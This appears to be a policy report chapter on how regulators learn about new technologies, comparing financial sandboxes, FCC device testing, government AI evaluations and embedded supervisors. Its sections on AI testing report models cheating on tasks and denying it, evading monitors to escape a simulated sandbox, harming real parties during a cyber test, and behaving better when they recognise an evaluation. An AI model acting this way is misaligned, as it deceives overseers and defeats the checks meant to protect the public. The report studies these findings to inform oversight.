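Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much. Firms that designed their products to comply with existing law don't need to join, and neither do firms that claim the law does not apply to them. Regulators then choose among the applicants, often without clear criteria, so the results come from an unusual group of firms.

Allen also argues that a regulator who has picked a firm and helped it becomes partly responsible for its success, and may turn into its "cheerleader", a term she takes from the law professor Deirdre Ahern. Such a regulator may be slow to notice problems and reluctant to share information with other regulators running trials for rival firms. The FCA's 2017 measures of success make this worry plausible, because a firm's failure to launch would have lowered the figures for its case officer's work.

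Her most worrying example comes from Canada, where the legal scholar Douglas Sarro studied how securities regulators handled crypto trading platforms. Regulators kept applying special sandbox terms to the platforms long after they had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on risks only when these resembled familiar ones from ordinary securities trading, or after consumers had suffered serious harm. Even after years of close contact with the platforms, officials were therefore slow to spot what was new about them.

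Sandboxes also require a lot of resources. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations, written with a Cambridge research centre, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without live trials. Buckley and colleagues, whom Allen quotes, argue that sandboxes became popular because they promised innovation without much demand on staff, but that regulators who want results have to supply people to advise firms.

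One case from the FCA's advice service lends some support to the idea that talking is often enough. An Australian company, moneyGPS, wanted to offer digital financial guidance in Britain and asked how the rules would treat it. The FCA gave it an informal view, and the company adjusted its plans and looked for a partner. The FCA learned about a new business model without waiving any rules.

New Zealand's experience was discouraging too. Its Financial Markets Authority ran a sandbox as a pilot, a trial of the regulator's own procedure before it commits to a permanent one. According to Finance Magnates' *Frustration With Uncertainty, Cost* (2026), 24 firms expressed interest in December 2024 and the regulator admitted six. Seventeen months later, the regulator's timeline identified only one that had reached the market, and that firm's business was up for sale. The regulator did publish a 15-page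 report on what it had learned, and such lessons can justify a pilot even when the products fail.

### What can be said for sandboxes

Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, defends the rationale for sandboxes that Allen attacks. He thinks their core purpose is to let agencies see how new applications interact with existing or proposed rules, and that they work if the law creating them states this purpose. He criticises the SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Congress, for focusing too narrowly on job creation. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), by the American campaign group Public Citizen, draws on Allen's work to argue that large technology companies would use sandboxes to evade consumer protection and other laws.

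As Allen points out, officials cannot learn from a sandbox how common a practice is. But one successful trial is enough to show that something is feasible, such as having an AI adviser explain its recommendations in words customers understand. A failed trial is weaker evidence, since a better-funded firm might have succeeded.

Live tests are also more useful for questions the firm can't answer itself, such as how customers behave when software rather than a person gives the advice. A conversation will usually settle whether a rule applies to a product. Officials could therefore keep live tests for gaps in understanding and handle the rest through an advice service, which would save money and avoid some of the legal relief that worries Allen.

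The risk of cheerleading seems harder to remove. It would help to have one official assist the firm and another, with no stake in the outcome, write up the findings, and to publish the failures alongside the successes. In the first year of the British sandbox, one firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. The FCA listed this among its signs of success because the safeguard had worked.

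### Protected submissions

Officials can also get information without a trial by inviting protected submissions, which they promise not to use against the firm. The EPA's amnesty shows that firms may hand over a great deal once they no longer fear a penalty. But those firms already had a legal duty to submit their studies, so officials cannot assume that a promise would work as well where no duty exists.

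Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can sometimes hide its activities from monitoring software. Discussing this with officials would gain it about $200,000, through their advice and a more sensible rule later. But it thinks there is a 5% chance that officials would respond by delaying a product, which would cost it $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If a promise of protection cuts that chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the developer has a reason to talk. If the developer trusts the promise only enough to cut the chance to 2%, the expected loss is $400,000 and it still keeps quiet.

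The wording therefore matters a great deal, and officials have to settle several points before they make an offer:

- Whether the promise covers only penalties, or also decisions about the firm's products. A developer that fears a delay will care little about a promise not to fine it.
- Whether it covers the document or the facts in it. If it covers the facts, a firm could hand over its worst discovery in order to stop the regulator ever acting on it. If it covers only the document, officials can still act on the same facts when they learn them from someone else.
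- Who may read the submission. Officials cannot forget what they have read, so the people who decide on the firm's products should not be among the readers.
- What happens if the submission reveals an immediate danger to the public. Officials can hardly promise to do nothing, but the wider they make this exception, the less they will hear about the dangers that matter most.

Protected submissions are best suited to working out what to ask, much like tips that investigators confirm with a second source. If three of the twelve invented developers privately report that their models can evade monitors, officials can use their formal powers to ask all twelve a precise question about it. But the developers that said nothing will easily guess why officials are asking, and may suspect who prompted the question.

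One of the FCA's sandbox tools is a letter promising no enforcement action, which protects a firm for what it does under observation. A protected submission is a related bargain, but it applies to things the firm already knows, including failures from years ago, so it could cover work that never became a product.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, or to share one with other states. In December 2025 the European Commission consulted on common rules for the sandboxes, and in late May 2026 it was still working out the details, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

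The Act describes a sandbox as a controlled environment in which companies can develop, train and test innovative AI systems for a limited time before selling them. The company and the national authority agree on a plan, and the wording quoted by Nabil allows testing in real-world conditions. Participants can use documents from the sandbox as evidence that they comply with the Act. That gives them a reason to keep good records and gives officials an example of compliance in practice.

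If national authorities ask different questions and keep records in different forms, they will struggle to combine what they learn. Companies could also apply wherever they expect the most lenient treatment. Common rules would help with both problems, so the delay in agreeing on them does more harm than it appears to.

Cooperation between authorities is possible but has a weak record. A network of financial regulators opened applications for joint cross-border tests in October 2020. Firms had to meet the entry criteria of every country they wanted to operate in. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round. An EU-wide sandbox would have the advantage of a single AI Act, but companies would still deal with different authorities, and some products would also fall under separate privacy or finance rules.

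### Large developers that need no relief

A start-up may join a sandbox because it cannot legally serve its first customer otherwise. A frontier developer can usually release a new chatbot to millions of people without a licence, so it gains nothing from a licensing exemption, while the test would take up staff time and expose its methods to officials.

Developers already take part in the FCA's schemes as suppliers. The FCA has announced that Anthropic is giving members of the second Supercharged Sandbox group access to its Claude models. The FCA can watch how financial firms use Claude, but Anthropic is not the company under test. The arrangement saves small firms money, but the regulator is also promoting the products of a company whose risks it may later have to judge.

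The FCA's AI Live Testing looks at the whole system a financial firm uses, including its controls and the people who check the output, rather than focusing on the underlying model, because the FCA thinks risks can be understood only in the context of a particular use. This suits a financial regulator, since the same model may be harmless in a filing system and dangerous in a debt advice service. It suits an AI regulator less well, because some hazards, such as a model's ability to find security flaws, are present wherever the model is used.

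Officials can still learn something about a model through the firms that use it. Suppose six firms in a sandbox build different products on the same model, and five find that it invents account details when a record is missing. The fault is probably in the model, and officials could raise it with the developer. This would be much harder to see from a single firm, which might blame its own software. A sandbox could collect this evidence with little extra work by recording which model and version each firm used.

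Customers cannot tell officials about models that the developer has not released, so officials studying internal deployment would need the developer to take part. Officials would have to offer it something other than regulatory relief. The developer might value an early and reliable view on whether its testing would satisfy a future rule, especially if changing the tests later would delay a launch. In the EU, a voluntary trial could also cover work before release, which the Commission may be unable to ask about under Article 91.

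A developer would probably accept such an offer for a model it was proud of. It would choose the model, the version and the date, so officials would see a well-prepared test under conditions the developer had agreed to. They could learn how good testing can be and what it costs, which would help them judge whether a demanding rule is feasible, but not what the developer does in an ordinary week or when a rival has just released something better. A regulator could find that out by making participation compulsory, but it would need legal powers over the developer and staff of its own to run the tests.

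## Tests run by the regulator

A regulator with its own laboratory can measure what a product does instead of relying on what the firm chooses to show it. This is worth the effort mainly when firms disagree about a measurable fact, or when nobody has measured it yet. Neither was true when the FDA's chemists tested cigarettes for added nicotine, because the companies already knew what they put in them.

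In May 2004 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, television and telephones, proposed letting low-power wireless devices use "white spaces", the television channels that no station uses in a given area. Equipment makers thought the devices could avoid occupied channels, but broadcasters expected them to spoil viewers' reception. The FCC's *Unlicensed Operation in the TV Broadcast Bands* (2009) reports that by October 2006 the written comments still did not contain enough information for final rules, so the agency decided to run tests.

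Such tests usually go through these steps:

1. Officials obtain the product. They can buy it, borrow it from the firm or use a legal power to demand it.
2. They write a protocol, which sets out what they will measure, under what conditions and how many times. If firms on both sides can comment on it before testing starts, the losing side will find it harder to blame the method.
3. They test in a laboratory, where they can change one condition at a time.
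4. They test in the field, where conditions are messier and closer to ordinary use.
5. They publish the method and the results.
6. They let firms contest the results, and repeat any test that had a real flaw.

### The first television tests

In December 2006 the FCC invited companies to submit devices, and two each sent a prototype. Both devices checked for television signals to find an empty channel, a technique called spectrum sensing.

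The FCC was considering a rule requiring devices to detect signals as weak as −116 dBm. On the dBm scale, a signal 10 points lower has a tenth of the power. Jones and Phillips (2007), in *Initial Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices*, found that the first device, Prototype A, detected digital signals reliably only at −95 dBm or above. It therefore needed a signal about 126 times as strong as the proposed limit.

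The engineers then took Prototype A to four sites where people watched broadcast television, and recorded how often it reported a channel as free.

| Channel | Average share of the time the device reported it free |
|---|---|
| Analogue station broadcasting | 19% |
| Digital station broadcasting, and the TV at the site could show it | 58% |
| Digital station broadcasting, but too weak for the TV | 85% |
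| No station expected | 85% |

A perfect sensor would have scored 0% in the first three rows and 100% in the last. Prototype A could not tell a weak digital station from an empty channel, and it missed more than half of the digital stations that people at the site could watch. When its transmitter used an occupied channel, it disrupted a television up to 87 metres away.

Prototype B did much better in the laboratory, detecting signals at about −115 dBm, but its maker said it was not suitable for field testing and asked the FCC to leave it out. The agency therefore had field results only for the worse sensor. Firms that lend their products voluntarily can also withhold them from tests they expect to fail.

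Jones and Phillips warned that the prototypes might not show what the industry could build with more time. The builder of the failed device later found that its sensor had not been working properly. A tester can guard against this by asking the builder to confirm, before field tests begin, that a unit works as designed.

Two broadcasters' trade associations, MSTV and NAB (2007), contested the results from the opposing side. In August 2007 they argued that a companion FCC study showed that portable devices would also disrupt cable television. That study had tested only three television sets, which was enough to show that interference could happen at fairly low power, but not how many homes it would affect.

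### The second round

In October 2007 the FCC asked for more devices. It published a test plan the following January, partly so that outsiders could observe, and started testing a week later. Five organisations sent devices: Adaptrum, Microsoft, Motorola, Philips and the Institute for Infocomm Research. Microsoft's device malfunctioned during the tests and was not replaced.

Jones, Phillips and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices Phase II* that all the devices detected a clean signal on a single channel at −116 dBm or weaker. When the engineers added a fairly strong station on the neighbouring channel, sensitivity fell sharply. Some devices lost 60 to 70 decibels, so they needed a signal at least a million times as strong. People living near a transmitter would often have such a neighbouring station, so a laboratory test without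 one would have been badly misleading.

At nine field sites, the devices mostly recognised occupied channels, but three of them sometimes reported a channel as free when a viewer could have watched it. The Philips device reported most channels as occupied, whether they were or not. A device like that would not disturb anyone, but it would have almost no channels to use. The engineers caught this because they tested the devices on free channels as well as occupied ones. Wireless microphones share the television channels, and at a football stadium near Washington and a Broadway theatre, the Philips device reported the microphones' channels as occupied even when the microphones were off.

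Motorola's device could also find its own location and look it up in a database of stations. Using both the database and its sensor, it correctly identified every occupied channel.

Five FCC engineers from other bureaus reviewed the test report before publication. Bucher, Dillon and colleagues (2008), in *Peer Review Panel Report on OET Report FCC/OET 08-TR-1005*, judged the tests thorough but would have liked more scans. For most measurements, the testers had run 30 trials at each signal strength and looked for the level at which a device never missed a signal. A device that missed one signal in fifty would still have a 55% chance of a perfect score in 30 trials (0.98³⁰). It would have almost no chance of a perfect score in 1,000 trials, but only Motorola's device was tested that many times.

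In *Peer Review of Prototype TV White Space Device Phase II Study* (2008), Julius Knapp, the FCC's chief engineer, replied that more trials were impractical. One device took 185 seconds to scan a channel, so 1,000 trials would have taken more than 51 hours for a single data point. The laboratory also lacked the signal generators to imitate several neighbouring stations at once. Knapp's staff were reluctant to transmit outside the laboratory because the signal might interfere with television reception.

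The FCC's report on white space devices opened by saying that they had met the burden of "proof of concept". Its engineers claimed this only for sensing combined with a location database, and their field results support the claim, though they come from one device at nine sites. Sensing performed poorly in some realistic conditions. Doug Lung, a columnist for the broadcasting trade press, had a point about this when he warned readers not to judge the results by the opening paragraph (Lung, in *FCC Report Reveals Likely White Space Device Interference Problems*).

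### What the FCC did with the results

The commissioners adopted rules on 4 November 2008, almost two years after the first invitation for prototypes and 20 days after the second report came out. That left little time to contest the final figures, although outsiders had been able to follow the testing since January.

The rules required most devices to find their location, consult an online database of protected stations and sense signals, although supporters of the devices had wanted to let portable ones rely on sensing alone. A company could still seek approval for a device that only senses, but the device would first have to pass laboratory and field tests open to the public.

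In September 2010 the FCC dropped the sensing requirement for devices that use the database. The FCC's *Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) explains that the database already provided most of the protection for television, and that the 2008 rules had required a device only to warn its user of a television signal, not to leave the channel. It also explains that sensing protected too many wireless microphones, because a device could not tell licensed microphones from the far more numerous unlicensed ones, which had no right to protection. The FCC instead reserved two channels everywhere for microphones.

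The tests probably influenced the 2008 rules more than the 2010 change, which depended largely on legal questions such as who deserved protection. They showed the FCC, before companies had sold millions of devices, that a rule based on sensing alone would be risky. If the FCC had relied on written comments, it would have had to choose between two groups of engineers who confidently disagreed.

### Government tests of AI models

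Governments now test AI models in a similar way, though most of the agencies that do so do not write the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, tests leading models before and after release. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. AISI began in 2023 with no legal power to demand a model, so its early access depended on developers' consent.

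The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. Developers' consent matters less for models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

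The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, covering abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, among others. One test measured how long AISI staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies. Officials writing a rule could use a measure like this to compare developers, because the same team tests each one with the same aim. The *Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations.

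In 2026 AISI published results on how models behave as well as what they can do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked, so officials could not find out whether a model had cheated just by asking it.

In December AISI reported that models were becoming harder to monitor. One experiment asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed computing environment) while monitoring software watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. When a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it got out without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting every run, it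 escaped undetected in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is more useful for judging the monitoring software, and the 16% figure for judging how often this model would cause trouble if asked.

AISI also reported a 32% result for a newer model under the code name DERWENT, without naming its developer. Code names may make developers more willing to share unreleased models, but they also mean nobody outside can contest the result.

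### Tests that reach real people

AISI can get deep access to models. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off to see what the model could do without them. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

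AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after this. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it then made, which were tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, about eight weeks after it made the incident public.

The FCC faced a milder version of this problem with its transmitter. Field tests are informative because they take place in real conditions, which also means they can hurt outsiders. Even a laboratory test of an AI agent can become a field test if the agent is poorly isolated. A regulator that tests dangerous products therefore needs safety rules at least as strict as those it would impose on firms, and should allow for the months it may lose if those rules fail.

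### The power to test under the AI Act

The EU has gone further than voluntary access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself. According to Christoph, it can do so if the information a company supplied under Article 91 was insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, has issued an alert about a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to the same limit as one that gives a false answer.

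Pre-release tests of AI models in the EU will probably still need the developer's agreement, because the AI Act exempts research and testing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that looks doubtful as a general claim.

On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing written replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had apparently not reached the testing stage with either company. Article 92 may be useful even if the Commission rarely uses it, because a company that knows officials can test its model has more reason to describe it accurately. That effect depends on the Commission having people who can run the tests, and its AI Office is short of staff. Christoph thinks qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer.

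### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when someone is testing it, whereas a television device behaves the same way in a laboratory whether or not anyone is measuring it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it "evaluation awareness".

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

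Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they think they might be being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the finding tentative, and it comes from a single task, but a regulator that had seen only the 7% result would have thought the model took the shortcut about five times less often than it did without that line.

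Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was correct or false. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the aim wrongly. A model might, for example, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push past a warning it would normally obey.

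So officials cannot simply adjust a test score upwards or downwards. They can still learn more from some results than from others. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and 80% of the time if it does, because it then behaves well. The chance that the model is unsafe, given the result, would be:

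| | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model does not recognise the test | 17% | 94% |
| Unsafe model recognises the test | 46% | 80% |

If a model recognises a test, a pass hardly moves officials from their starting point of 50%, but a failure is still strong evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason for some care, because a failure may overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use.

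### Partial remedies

Testers can measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results by running the same task with and without a line identifying it as a test, as peralice did, and publishing both figures. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic published almost no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, but cheema found little on whether those choices made the model look better or worse. The comparison with and without the line works less well as models become more suspicious. If a model already suspects a test in 96% of runs, the runs without the line are a poor control group.

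Testers could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but at a 96% rate of suspicion, only 40 of 1,000 runs would be left. If the model behaved well in all 40, the true rate of bad behaviour could still plausibly be as high as 7%, compared with about 0.3% if it had behaved well in 1,000 usable runs. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

Developers also try to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among its methods. It also lists monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave. A regulator would struggle to build a realistic simulation alone, because the developer holds the records of real use. A tester who can only send a model questions and read its answers also cannot see the signals inside it. Article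 92's wording on technical access may be broad enough to cover those signals, but voluntary testers would have to negotiate access.

These difficulties affect tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it treated the network as real. If it fails, officials have to consider whether it held back. They might therefore ask for the developer's own results on similar tasks and treat the highest score as the best estimate of the model's ability.

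## Examiners placed inside the firm

Tests and examinations show officials a firm at one moment, and the firm usually knows about them in advance. For a few very large firms, regulators keep the same people watching all year. In 2017 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team for each of 13 firms, among them Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A few years earlier, each of the largest US banks had 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff assigned only to it.

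### A week on a dedicated team

Suppose that a team of 16 covers one large bank, and one examiner on it follows the AI models that the bank uses for lending. Her week might go like this:

- On Monday she reads the bank's daily and weekly risk reports, as she does for much of her time. Loan officers overrode the model in 4% of cases last month, up from 2%.
- On Tuesday she has a regular meeting with the manager responsible for testing models. She asks about the overrides, and how the bank became comfortable with leaving the model in use.
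- On Wednesday she reads the papers for the bank's model committee and sits in on its meeting. She learns that the supplier updated the model six weeks ago.
- On Thursday she asks for the test results on the updated version. The bank has none, because it treated the update as routine.
- On Friday the team compares notes. A colleague who follows the bank's suppliers has heard of two other updates that nobody tested.

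A written questionnaire would probably have missed this gap, because the bank could truthfully have answered that it tests every new model. The examiner found it only because she could follow up on a small change in a routine number.

The lead examiner can now raise the matter with the bank's head of risk, ask for a written explanation, or propose a formal finding. In the programme GAO studied, however, a committee chaired by a senior official from Washington set priorities and made some supervisory decisions.

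Regulators usually move examiners to another firm after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they supervise. Each time an examiner leaves, the team loses some of its knowledge of the firm. On a team of 16 with a four-year limit and evenly spread arrivals, four people leave every year. If a newcomer needs a year to learn how the firm works, a quarter of the team is still learning at any time. A two-year limit would raise that to half.

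### Presence, attention and access

A resident examiner's job combines three features that regulators can also provide separately.

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have offices at the power plants they oversee, which makes sense because they need to look at pumps and valves. Most of what matters in a bank is on a computer, but the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long stationed staff in the largest banks. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

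Continuous attention means that the same people follow a firm all year, while access rights determine which documents, systems and meetings they can see. An investor may follow a company every day and still see only what it publishes. A Federal Trade Commission study order gives officials wide access, but only once. An examiner placed inside the firm without the right to open files would learn little beyond what people say in conversation.

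For officials studying AI developers, access probably matters most. Being on site would matter mainly for material that should stay in the building for security reasons, such as the internal workings of an unreleased model.

### The case for continuous supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision suits a field where officials are still unsure what to require. Supervisors can collect information and build expertise while the government holds off on rigid rules, then act quickly if something looks dangerous. Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could then ask for regular reports, observe internal meetings and find out how developers use their own unreleased models. At first they might only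 pass good safety practices from one developer to another. Later they could delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

The argument for continuous attention from examiners is stronger when technology changes quickly. Suppose examiners spend four weeks a year at a developer, and its staff spend three weeks of that year using a model that has not finished its safety tests. If the two periods fall at random, the chance that they overlap is about (4 + 3)/52, or 13%. The examiners might still find out afterwards, but only if the developer kept records and the examiners knew to look.

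Continuous supervision is also harder to game than an annual examination, because examiners can ask questions without notice. A firm can still keep information from its examiners, who rely on it to collect and summarise most of what they read.

Placing examiners inside firms is too expensive for industries with many firms. A team of 16 at each of the twelve invented developers would take 192 people, more than work in the EU's whole AI Office. Teams of three would take only 36 people, but they could read far less.

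Wills lists several drawbacks, including arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for firms about how to comply, and the risk that hackers will target supervisors to get company secrets, but judges that none of them outweighs the case for supervision. That view is reasonable, but it rests mostly on the fact that governments already supervise banks, aviation and nuclear power, which does not show how well that supervision works.

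### Capture

The main objection is regulatory capture. GAO defines a captured regulator as one that serves private interests, such as those of the industry it regulates, at the public's expense. Some scholars use the term only when the industry set out to influence the regulator. GAO also looked at other threats to examiners' independence, which seems right for dedicated teams. An examiner who has spent four years with the same managers may come to find their explanations reasonable even if nobody has tried to persuade her. She may also hope to work for the bank at a much higher salary.

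In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned an outside study of its supervision from David Beim of Columbia Business School. Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from a weak form of capture, in which it deferred to the firms and so did not strictly enforce requirements. The New York Fed's president said it had since reorganised its supervision group. The problem mattered because the New York Fed supervised nine of the 13 firms that had dedicated teams in 2017.

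GAO described several safeguards in the newer system:

- Four regional Reserve Banks supervised the 13 firms, and the Board in Washington oversaw their decisions.
- Separate teams compared firms on particular issues, so a firm's own team was not the only one to see its files.
- Regional staff had ways to take their views directly to Board officials.
- Ethics rules limited examiners' investments and borrowing, and kept them off work where they had a conflict.

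GAO also found that officials had policies on the "revolving door" between the Federal Reserve and the industry, but did not systematically collect data on where examiners had worked before or went afterwards, so they could not apply those policies well. GAO made six recommendations. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with them, though it pointed to work already under way.

GAO relied largely on policies, internal reviews, interviews and focus groups. These are good for finding missing safeguards but poor for judging how far examiners have been captured, because a captured examiner would sincerely describe her own judgement as sound.

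A more direct check would be to have outsiders examine the same files. Suppose a resident team has found eight problems at a firm, and a visiting team that has not seen the list finds six, four of which are on it. If the two teams find problems independently, the firm has about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, so the resident team has found roughly two-thirds of them. The true total is probably higher, because some problems are hard for anybody to spot. The two that only the visitors found deserve the closest look. If the residents never noticed them, they may need more staff or training. If they noticed them but accepted the firm's explanation, capture is a real possibility.

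Capture also distorts the information that reaches the officials writing a rule. An examiner who has got used to a risky practice stops reporting it, so the officials never learn that it exists.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also know about a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its supervisors had already told it to fix weaknesses in its risk management, and some of those findings were still open when it failed.

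The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did identify problems, had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The failure was therefore partly one of knowledge, but more access would not have helped with findings supervisors had already written down.

In Wills's account, supervision needs both information and the willingness to use discretion. Safeguards against capture can weaken that willingness, since the layers of sign-off that stop a team from going easy on its bank can also slow the team down.

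A regulator could make better use of unresolved findings by counting them across firms. If one developer has gone nine months without restricting access to its unreleased models, its examiners should press it to do so. If seven of twelve developers have gone that long, officials have evidence that private pressure is not working and that they may need a rule.

### Embedded assessors at AI companies

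AI developers have started to give outsiders access without any law requiring it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

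Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it stands to gain from this conclusion. But the point is supported by the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation inside OpenAI.

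On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving internal access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of some sensitive material.

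A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is studying misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an examiner.

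Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. The terms support this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site with "a handful" of models and selected documents, and calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly which requests OpenAI turned down. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

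### Who pays, who publishes and who redacts

Bank examiners and embedded assessors work under very different terms.

| | Federal Reserve team at a large bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Agreement | Agreement |
| Who pays | The Federal Reserve, which funds itself | Donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
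| Who can publish | The Federal Reserve, which normally keeps findings on one bank private | METR | Transluce, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Who can redact | The bank has no say | Anthropic, for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Who gets the full findings | The regulator | METR and Anthropic | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

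The assessors look fairly independent financially. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Examiners can be captured through social ties as well as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges is plainly right about authority, because METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it is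 not a substitute for a supervisor. It can still be a good source of information, as long as Anthropic does not end the arrangement when the findings become awkward. OpenAI has to approve the individuals Transluce sends, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners.

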